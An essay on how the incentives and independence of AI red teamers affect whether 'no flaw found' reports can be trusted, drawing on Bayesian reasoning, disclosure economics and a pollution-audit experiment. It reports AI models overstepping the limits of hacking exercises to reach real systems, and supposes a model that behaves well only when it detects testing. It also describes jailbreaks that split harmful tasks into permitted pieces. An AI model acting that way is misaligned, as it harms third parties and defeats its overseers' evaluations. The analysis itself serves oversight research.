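# How the incentives and independence of AI red teamers affect whether a finding of nothing can be trusted

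## Red-team null results and who produces them

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave dangerously, to learn whether that is possible. A red teamer might try to talk a chatbot into writing ransomware, or give an AI agent a task it could cheat on and watch what it does. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the term came from military war games, in which "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", and then spread to computer security, where a red team attacks a network as a real intruder would. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...".

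Red teaming is looser in practice than the definition suggests. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices, and many people also use the term for simply testing what a model can do. So "we red-teamed the model" may mean weeks of attacks by experts or an afternoon of scripted prompts.

A null result is a report that a search for a dangerous behaviour or flaw found none. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 states, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes about a new model.

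In a draft framework for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic defines one as an unusual way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. "Critical" is the top of a five-step scale. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A jailbreak that worked against only one target, or that took a specialist months to discover, might well not be rated critical.

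Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms Anthropic contracted, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attack code for software vulnerabilities that were already public. The firm got none from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one of them the model had only found and patched a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into harmless-looking pieces, each of which the policy also permits, and four of those ten ended in a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. None of the 11 changes the headline finding, and perhaps none should. But Anthropic decided that they did not count, and readers can see that decision only because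 Anthropic published the details.

### What rests on a null result

The most visible decision is whether to release a model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, and cited more than 1,000 hours of testing that had found no universal jailbreak. Much of that testing came from a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. SC Media reported about 100,000 attempts, which turned up two jailbreaks that each worked on only one task.

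Within weeks, someone found a jailbreak that prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the model was returning with a new classifier (an AI filter that blocks dangerous requests), which stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that it had found no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5 either. The company may rank the June technique below critical, or it may be describing the model as patched. In both cases, a reader would be wrong to conclude that nobody had found a serious way around the safeguards.

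Null results also serve as premises in longer arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a formal case that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophe. One numbered step is that severe hidden misalignment (roughly, a model with harmful aims that nobody has noticed) is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". That step relies on what the assessment looked for and did not find. OpenAI likewise cites internal and external jailbreak testing as grounds for calling its GPT-6 Astra much more robust than the model before it. People outside these companies have to decide whether to buy the model, build on it or regulate it, often with little evidence beyond the developer's account of its own testing. CSET warns that they tend to take such results as a guarantee, when a red-team exercise shows only how the system behaved at one time under particular conditions.

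### Showing a flaw and asserting its absence

CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, which limits how far a finding of nothing can be trusted.

Someone who finds a flaw can supply the prompt, the model version and the output, and anyone with access can try to reproduce it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including whether their forms asked for evidence and for steps to reproduce the problem. Three of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous. This is workable because a recipient who can reproduce a jailbreak on their own machine doesn't have to trust the person who reported it, even if that person is a rival or has no credentials.

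The same holds when the flaw is a model's own misconduct. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had good reason to hope the finding was wrong, but it could check the nine transcripts itself and publish what it saw. If AISI had instead reported 43 clean runs, the transcripts would have shown that nothing happened in those runs, and the question would have been whether they were the right 43 things to try.

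Positive findings can still be disputed. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, as SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. But when the finder has shared the evidence, any dispute is about how to interpret it, and a third party can examine it and form their own view.

When a red team reports finding nothing, an outsider can either believe it or repeat the search. Repeating it takes a lot of work, and often only the developer can do it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large such a search can be. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, staff found a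 set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first search could have fallen short without anyone being dishonest. The second deserves more confidence, partly because it was broad and partly because it found all four incidents that were already known, which is some evidence that its methods could detect such incidents. However, an outsider could not repeat it without getting the transcripts from Anthropic, and a repeat using the same methods would tend to miss the same things.

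### Two ways for a null result to be wrong

If a public report lists no flaw when one exists, either the red team missed it or the red team found it and outsiders never heard. The detection probability is the chance that a given search finds a flaw that exists, and the reporting probability is the chance that outsiders learn of a flaw once it is found. The product of the two is the chance that outsiders learn of a real flaw, and how far a null result can be trusted depends on that product.

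Incentives separately affect the chance that a red teamer finds a flaw and the chance that outsiders hear about it. A search incentive is whatever the red teamer gains or loses by finding a flaw. A reporting incentive is whatever the red teamer or the developer gains or loses by telling outsiders. An employee may search hard, because each flaw caught before launch spares the company embarrassment, yet have no say over what the company publishes. A hostile critic would publish anything but may have only a weekend and access to the public product. Higher pay would not give the employee a say over publication, and a promise of free publication would do little to help the critic find flaws.

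Deciding what counts as a finding is part of reporting. Even if a tester searches hard and tells the developer everything, the headline result can be "none found" because someone classed the discoveries as permitted behaviour or too minor to mention. That classification is sometimes correct, but the person making it still has an incentive to report one result over another.

### Who does the searching

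First-party testers are the developer's own staff. They do most of the work: Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house.

Second-party testers are outsiders whom the developer hires or invites. They include Trajectory Labs, hackers who take part in a company's bug bounty, and embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer's offices with access to internal systems.

Third-party testers do not need the developer's money or invitation. They are usually academic groups that attack a released model through an ordinary account. Writers on AI policy often use "third-party" for any outside evaluator, hired or not, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether the developer hired the evaluator.

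Government testers, such as AISI, are publicly funded, but they may still need the developer's cooperation to access a model before its release.

OpenAI's white paper divides red teamers into only two categories, internal and external. In it, Ahmad and colleagues argue that bringing in independent experts strengthens trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". It can, but "external" covers both a contractor hoping for the next contract and a professor who has never dealt with the company, and they do not have the same conflicts.

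### Five kinds of independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever provides the resources for the test. Breaking this definition into separate questions helps when assessing a particular tester.

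| Independence of | A tester has it when |
|---|---|
| Money | its income does not come from the developer |
| Appointment | someone other than the developer chooses it and decides whether to keep it |
| Access | the developer cannot withhold or withdraw the models, tools and information that the test needs |
| Publication | it can tell outsiders what it found, in its own words, without the developer's consent |
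| Social ties | its people have no friendships, past jobs or hoped-for jobs at the developer that a bad finding would strain |

A tester may be independent in some respects but not in others. Adan and colleagues give the examples of an evaluator who publishes freely but relies on resources that could disappear, and one who has plenty of technical resources but faces restrictions on its findings. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it were never more than partially independent.

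Developers sometimes support evaluators by giving them free use of their models, which makes money and access easy to confuse. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the funding lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control, since the provider may be able to withdraw them. An evaluator who has never accepted a payment from a developer can still depend on it for access to the next model. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's writing about researchers' dependence on the technology industry, and describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access. Testers can feel this pressure without any threat from the developer, because they can work out for themselves what they might lose.

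Access also limits what a willing red teamer can find. AISI ran Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled, a configuration that someone with an ordinary account cannot get. That person may be independent in money, appointment, publication and social ties, and may honestly report that an attack on the public product found nothing. Their null result is some evidence about the public product but almost none about the underlying model.

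A developer that picks its own testers can bias the result without asking anyone to hold back, by choosing testers who are lenient or whose expertise is in other areas. Testers who want to be chosen again may also soften their reports. The freedom to publish protects against a developer suppressing findings, but it does not make testers search harder, and they may still choose not to publish for fear of losing the next job.

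Social ties are the hardest of the five for an outsider to check. A contract records who pays, and a system card may list the firms that took part, but readers will rarely learn that the lead tester once shared an office with the head of the team under test. Such ties can improve a search, because a former employee may know where the weak points are, but that person may also find it harder to embarrass old friends in public.

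## Working out what a finding of nothing is worth

Suppose red teams test 1,000 AI systems for one particular flaw, such as a jailbreak that makes the model write working ransomware, and 300 of the systems have it. If the teams catch the flaw 90% of the time, they will find it in 270 systems and miss it in 30. If outsiders learn of every find, the other 730 systems will have clean reports, of which 700 are correct and 30 are misses. An outsider who sees one of these clean reports should therefore estimate the chance that the system has the flaw at 30 in 730, or about 4%.

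Suppose instead that outsiders hear about only half of the flaws the red team finds. The red team has worked just as hard, but 165 flawed systems now have clean reports: 30 whose flaws it missed and 135 whose flaws it found but outsiders never heard about. The chance that a system with a clean report is flawed rises to 165 in 865, or about 19%.

### The updating formula

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the prior, meaning the probability an outsider gives to the flaw before the search. Let d be the detection probability and r the reporting probability. Outsiders hear of an existing flaw with probability dr, so they hear nothing with probability 1 − dr. Assume that there are no false alarms, so that a system without the flaw always gets a clean report. Bayes' rule then gives:

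P(flaw exists, given a null result) = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

A null result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − dr. With a prior of 0.3, some combinations of d and r give the following results.

| Detection (d) | Reporting (r) | Chance of a flaw after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18% |

In the bottom row, the search is perfect, but each find has only an even chance of reaching the public. The remaining probability is still 18%, because better searching cannot raise dr above r. For an outsider who starts at 30% to get below 5%, dr must be about 0.88, so d and r must each be at least that high.

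Testing effort also provides less assurance when finds may go unreported. Raising d from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the chance of a flaw from 23% to 4% if every find is reported, but only from 27% to 19% if half are. A developer that hires more testers but keeps control over what they publish therefore gains rather little credibility.

The prior probability that the system has a flaw matters too. With d at 0.9 and r at 1, a finding of nothing lowers a prior of 5% to about 0.5%, but lowers a prior of 90% only to 47%, so two readers who agree about how good a red team was can still disagree about the system. Someone who remembers the jailbreak that surfaced within weeks of Claude Fable 5's launch may reasonably start with a high prior for the next model.

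### What goes into d and r

A red team's d depends on the flaw and on how the team looks for it. If a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 attempts, and a tester makes 520 independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.999^520, or 41%. Getting to 90% would take about 2,300 attempts. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 attempts, 520 attempts have about a 0.5% chance of showing it, so finding nothing barely changes a 30% prior.

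*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same 520 trials to compare a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts with one that fails once in 2,000. The worse system is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to produce no failures, so finding none is weak evidence of which system was tested. The worse system is 1.54 times as likely to produce exactly one harmful output, and that result carries about 1.7 times as much information as finding none. As failures become rarer, the ratio for finding none approaches 1, the value at which the result carries no information.

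Red teamers usually follow up whatever looks promising rather than sampling at random, and this can raise d a good deal. *CART* (2026) compared replaying a fixed set of test cases with an adaptive search that used those cases as starting points. The adaptive search usually produced a higher failure rate, though the size of the difference varied between models. So a reader can infer little about d from the number of attempts without also knowing how the testers chose them.

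The reporting probability, r, also varies with the flaw. A developer may publish dozens of minor jailbreaks and still hesitate to publish one that would delay a launch. A good record of reporting small problems is therefore only weak evidence about r for the flaws that outsiders most want to hear about.

The assumption of no false alarms is a simplification that fits automated red teaming poorly. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple pattern-matching scorers supplied with most such tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attempts really succeed, only about one in seven flagged replies is a real success.

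False alarms have little effect on the formula's result. If a search wrongly reported a flaw in 20% of sound systems, the 4% in the top row would become 5%. Sorting the alarms is a larger problem, because r falls whenever the person doing it dismisses a real flaw as false.

### How the stakes set the effort

The decision to stop looking depends on what the person making it stands to gain. Suppose a searcher finds an existing flaw at a rate of λ per hour, each hour costs c, and a find is worth B. The cost c includes wages, computing and the value of whatever else the searcher could have been doing. The gain B may be money, reputation or avoided harm.

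If the searcher currently believes with probability q that a flaw exists, the next hour brings an expected gain of about qλB and costs c. Carrying on pays as long as qλB is larger than c. Each fruitless hour lowers q, and the searcher stops when it has fallen to

q* = c/(λB)

Looking further ahead doesn't change the answer, because q only falls and so every later hour is worth less than the present one. The rule is a simple case of the principle in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), which is to stop once the reward for stopping is at least as large as the expected value of continuing.

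The stopping point also fixes the detection probability. After T hours, a searcher has found an existing flaw with probability 1 − e^(−λT), and belief reaches q* when

d = 1 − [q*/(1 − q*)] / [p/(1 − p)]

Suppose the prior is 0.3, the cost is $100 an hour, and λ is 0.01, which means an existing flaw takes 100 hours to find on average.

| Gain from a find (B) | Belief at which searching stops paying | Hours searched | Detection (d) |
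|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 10% | 135 | 0.74 |
| $250,000 | 4% | 233 | 0.90 |
| $1,000,000 | 1% | 375 | 0.98 |

If a find is worth $20,000, the searcher never starts, because the prior is already below the stopping point. In this example, a find must be worth more than about $33,000 (c divided by λp) to justify even one hour of searching.

If the searcher publishes everything and began with the same prior as the outsider, the outsider's belief after a null result is q*. An outsider who can estimate c, λ and B could work out what the null result is worth without knowing how long the search took. B is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, although a bounty programme's posted prizes give a minimum.

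A searcher who gains little from finding a flaw (a small B) may do nothing useful and still hand in a report. If B is negative, because a find would lose the searcher a client or delay a bonus, a real search isn't worthwhile for them however likely they think a flaw is, even if their time is free. Such a searcher does best by looking busy somewhere the flaw is unlikely to be. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that AI companies, and outside evaluators who want their business, may have an incentive to make evaluations too lax.

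Paying by the hour solves only part of this problem. It covers c, the contractor's hourly cost of searching, so the contractor will continue for as long as the client pays. But it gives the contractor no reason to raise λ, the hourly rate of finding a flaw if one exists. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1. Those hours had a 98% chance of finding an existing flaw if λ was 0.05, a 52% chance if it was 0.01, and only a 7% chance if it was 0.001. Readers can't tell from the number of hours which of these values is closest.

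*The importance of being honest* (Klein, 2016) studies a related problem, in which someone pays an agent to explore a hypothesis that may be false. An agent who shirks will never prove the hypothesis, and this looks the same as if the hypothesis were false. The agent can also fake a success, so a large B needs to come with a check on the finds, or it will reward invented ones.

The stopping rule assumes that there is one flaw to find, that the searcher knows λ, c and B and cares only about expected gain, and that λ stays constant. Testers who try their best ideas first will see λ fall, and will stop sooner. Testers who are still learning how the system works may see it rise, so it can make sense for them to continue through some unprofitable hours. A launch date may end the search early, whatever the testers believe.

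Overconfidence can also cut a search short. Suppose a developer's staff put the chance of a flaw at 5% and, given their stakes, should stop searching once it falls to 4%. In the example above, they would search for 23 hours and reach a d of only 0.21. If they found nothing, an outsider with a prior of 30% would lower it only to 25%. The staff stopped early because they already thought the system was safe, not because they shirked or concealed anything.

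### Repeated nulls from searchers of one kind

Developers often list several teams that all found nothing. The later teams' results add less evidence if the teams would tend to miss the same things.

Suppose a team's dr, the probability that it finds and reports an existing flaw, is equally likely to be 0.9 (strong) or 0.1 (weak), and outsiders can't tell which. On average, a team fails to report an existing flaw half the time, so one null result lowers an outsider's estimate of the probability of a flaw from 30% to 18%. A second team with the same dr then also reports nothing. If the flaw exists, a weak team is nine times as likely as a strong one to report nothing, so after the first null result there was a 90% chance that both teams were weak, and only an 18% chance that the second would report the flaw. The probability that both teams fail to report an existing flaw is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2,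 or 0.41, so the second null result lowers the outsider's estimate only to 15%.

If chance decides each team's type separately, the probability that two teams both stay silent about a real flaw is 0.5², or 0.25, and the outsider's probability that the flaw exists ends up at 10%. The gap between separately drawn teams and teams that all share one type widens quickly as teams are added. After ten nulls, the outsider's probability is 7% if the teams share one type and about 0.04% if their types were drawn independently. If the weak type could never reveal the flaw, no number of nulls from teams that share one type would bring that probability below about 18%.

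An outsider may therefore learn more from a weaker tester who works differently than from a second team like the first. After the first team finds nothing, the outsider's belief that a flaw exists is 18%. If a tester with a detection rate of only 0.3, independent of the first team's, also finds nothing, that belief falls to 13%. If another team of the original kind finds nothing instead, it falls only to 15%, even though that team's expected detection rate was 0.5 before the first search.

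Teams may share a weakness because they use the same attack tools or have the same restricted access to the model. If they all signed contracts that let the developer decide what gets published, the shared weakness is in r, and hiring teams with more varied skills will not help.

The AI itself could also be a common cause of several testers finding nothing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI, and argues that in a well-designed test the AI cannot distinguish testing from deployment. A model that could distinguish them might behave well for every tester and badly once deployed, in which case twenty null results would be little stronger evidence than one.

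### When silence counts as bad news

Outsiders seldom know r. Economists have proposed a way around this: consider what a developer with good news would have done.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them, and the seller cannot lie on the label. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". Likewise, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller can do no better than to disclose the true number.

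*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, buyers adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to them.

Applied to safety reports, the argument would start with five developers who each know how well their own model resists jailbreaks. Their scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, which is 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 publish. The average of those still silent is then 2, which gives the developer with a 3 a reason to publish. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes too. Only the worst model's score is unpublished, and buyers can infer that it is 1. Economists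 call this unraveling. If it worked for red teaming, r would hardly matter, because a missing result would be as damaging as a bad one.

The argument assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell and that buyers can check what sellers tell them. Milgrom points out that buyers must in effect also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reader of a system card can't verify that. A developer also never knows that its model has no flaw, only that its own search did not find one.

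Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. By this logic, someone reading a safety summary with ten good results should assume that any omitted results are no better than the weakest of the ten.

Even in a laboratory where the conditions hold, people are less sceptical of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and guessers earned more when it was accurate. Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers, but some withheld middling ones. They earned more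 by doing so, because guessers overestimated the withheld numbers. Immediate, repeated feedback on their own guesses reduced these mistakes. People who rely on safety reports rarely get such feedback, because a hidden flaw may take months to appear or may never appear.

Outsiders who treat a company's silence as bad news can meet resistance. Buck, a writer on the forum LessWrong who works with the AI safety group Redwood, recounts that AI Lab Watch, a project that graded AI companies, at first gave Google a poor security grade because the company had disclosed so little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the project less credible. As Buck describes it, an assessor who marks silence down may publish a score that insiders know is wrong, while one who makes a best guess rewards any company that is doing worse than expected and says nothing.

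### When outsiders cannot tell whether anyone searched

A seller may also be silent because it knows nothing. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their firm's future earnings. One of its explanations, which became a standard model, is that outsiders are unsure whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information.

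Even slight doubt about whether a developer has run a test can let it withhold a bad result, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a test gives each model a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and buyers value a silent developer's model at the average score of all silent developers' models. A developer that has run the test publishes only if its score is above that average. If a share i of developers have run the test, the cut-off, as a fraction x of the full scale, solves ix² + 2(1 − i)x − (1 − i) = 0. When half the developers have run the test, those with scores below 41 stay silent. The cut-off falls to 24 when 90% have run it and to 9 when 99% have.

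Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives a formula for how often a party that stays silent has no result to disclose. In the example, 71% of silent developers have no result when half of all developers test, and 32% have none when 90% test. A buyer who assumed that every silent developer was hiding a bad result would often be wrong, and this protects the developers who are hiding one.

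A developer that search for a danger for months without finding it can truthfully report that it "found no evidence of" the danger, but so can a developer that never looked. Unless the report lets readers tell whether a search took place and how thorough it was, the statement should affect their view of the danger no more than if the report hadn't mentioned it.

Penalising concealment can encourage it. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller caught hiding information pays damages to the buyer, and over a wide range of conditions, higher damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers expect some compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something, so they pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the government would not raise the price in this way, so the result applies more to compensation schemes than to penalties in general.

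### When testing is optional

In Dye's model, people have information by chance. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) lets them choose whether to acquire it. He concludes that their incentive to do so is too strong when they are free to keep the results to themselves, because they can disclose good results and withhold bad ones. Suppose a good test result would raise a developer's sales by $10 million, a bad one would lower them by $10 million, and the two are equally likely. If the developer has to publish either way, the test brings in nothing on average. If it can withhold the bad result, the test is worth at least $5 million.

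*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) considers firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. AI developers are in a similar position. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish favourable findings and suppress unfavourable ones. Consumers treat silence as some evidence of danger, but not proof, because a silent firm may never have tested. When disclosure is mandatory, firms reveal everything they know, but they test less. Either rule can be better for society.

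Compulsory publication raises r, the chance that outsiders hear of a flaw the developer has found, but it may lower d, the chance that the developer finds a flaw that exists. Suppose that d is 0.9 and r is 0.5, so outsiders who hear of no flaw put the chance that one exists at 19%. A law then forces the developer to publish everything it finds, and the developer, wary of what it might learn, tests less, so d falls to 0.4. Outsiders who hear of no flaw now put the chance at 20%, which leaves them slightly worse off than before. The law helps them only if d stays above 0.45. It may well do so, because developers have other reasons to test, such as preventing flaws from emerging after launch.

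Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if a government could perfectly regulate both testing and disclosure. Actual rules leave gaps. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A rule requiring AI developers to run particular tests would leave similar gaps, and a developer worried about what it might find would have little reason to run tests the rule didn't require.

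Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, extend Shavell's argument to sellers who already have suspicions about what they are selling. Under a duty to disclose, a homeowner who suspects water under the foundations may decide not to hire a surveyor, and so pass for an owner who simply never checked. A developer with private doubts about its model has the same reason not to commission a search. They also observe that a buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. A large customer or a regulator could ask a developer the same question about any danger its safety report leaves out.

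A developer that does test its model can still choose the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose what information to generate, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A finding of "no critical severity jailbreak" is a pass/fail result. Readers learn that the model passed but not by how much, and when the developer also wrote the severity scale, it chose the threshold for passing too.

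### When the number of tests is hidden

Suppose now that everyone knows a developer has tested its model, but not how many times. Its safety report describes ten red-team exercises, none of which found a flaw. The prior probability of a flaw is 30%, and each exercise has an independent 50% chance of catching a flaw if there is one. If the developer ran exactly ten exercises, the probability of a flaw falls to about 0.04%. If it ran twenty and reported ten clean ones, the probability falls only to about 20%, because even a flawed model has a 59% chance of giving at least ten clean results out of twenty.

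*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a biased researcher who can choose which results to report. When the audience cannot see how much research took place, the researcher does more of it than when the audience can, and in equilibrium reports all of it. For example, readers who expect twenty exercises will assume that a report of ten hides ten bad ones, so an honest developer has to run and publish all twenty. The extra research can benefit society, so a law requiring full disclosure might do harm by removing the reason to do it. Henry also identifies cases in which the researcher does withhold results, and a duty to disclose looks more attractive in those cases.

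*The Whole Truth?* reaches a similar conclusion about drug trials. In its model, companies that can suppress bad results need to do more testing to persuade the regulator. The regulator also approves more drugs, and the approved drugs are no worse on average.

Both results depend on the audience knowing roughly how much testing to expect. A drug regulator that has seen many applications may have a fair idea, but someone reading a system card usually doesn't, because another run of an automated attack costs little and developers can change their methods from one model to the next. A reader who doesn't know whether to expect ten exercises or a thousand can't tell that any are missing.

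## What other industries show about testers paid by the tested

Economic models predict that testers will search and report less when a finding would cost them money, but not how much less in practice. Factories, bond issuers, drug companies and trial lawyers have long paid for assessments that others rely on, and researchers in each field have found ways to measure how the payment affects those assessments.

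### Auditors whom the polluter hires

The best evidence comes from a two-year randomized experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory normally hires and pays a private firm to do the audit. Its staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the factory's air and water, and report to the factory and the regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false readings.

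Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and audit prices supported this. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed in the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

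- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where.
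- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants in the usual system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, probably because making up a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

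Under the usual system, about 85% of the auditors' readings across all pollutants were within the limit, compared with 56% of the colleges' readings. The new system cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. If the auditors' errors all favoured the factories, these figures show how far a clean report could be trusted under each system.

| | Readings truly over the limit | Share of those that auditors reported (dr) | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
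|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 44% | 0.35 | 34% |
| New system | 39% | 0.86 | 8% |

Under the usual system, a regulator who read that a pollutant was within the limit should have lowered their estimate of the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%.

The same audit firms reported more accurately under the new system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. Vetting the firms for good character would therefore have achieved little.

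About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because of cleaner water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate reports probably had the most effect on the dirtiest plants because the regulator was more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

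### What the Gujarat experiment leaves open

Every plant in the new system got random assignment of auditors, the pooled fee and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one of them would have done much alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, they would still win customers by being lenient, even with back-checks.

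The pay for accuracy began only in the second year, so the timing offers some evidence about its effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That comparison is not randomized and depends on the researchers having modelled the trends correctly. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks work by themselves, because audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at plants in the usual system. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might have begun colluding with auditors.

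Checking a pollution auditor is much easier than checking an AI red team. In Duflo and colleagues' study, the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second person could back-check a reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later. Red teams rarely have an agreed pass mark. If a second team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may have been lazy or the second may have had a better idea. AI evaluators could adopt the pooled fund and random assignment more easily than the back-checks, but the study's results come from using all three together.

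The conflict of interest carries over better. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most advanced AI largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Factories in Gujarat had less control because the law required them to file an audit, although about three in ten plants in the experiment filed none in a given year. Outsiders can also apply the comparison of price with cost to AI testing, since a red team that charged far less than a serious search would cost probably did not do one.

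### When the payer changes and the tester does not

Auditors in Gujarat often made up numbers. Payment can also shift the judgement of an established firm that does real work, as it seems to have done at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's.

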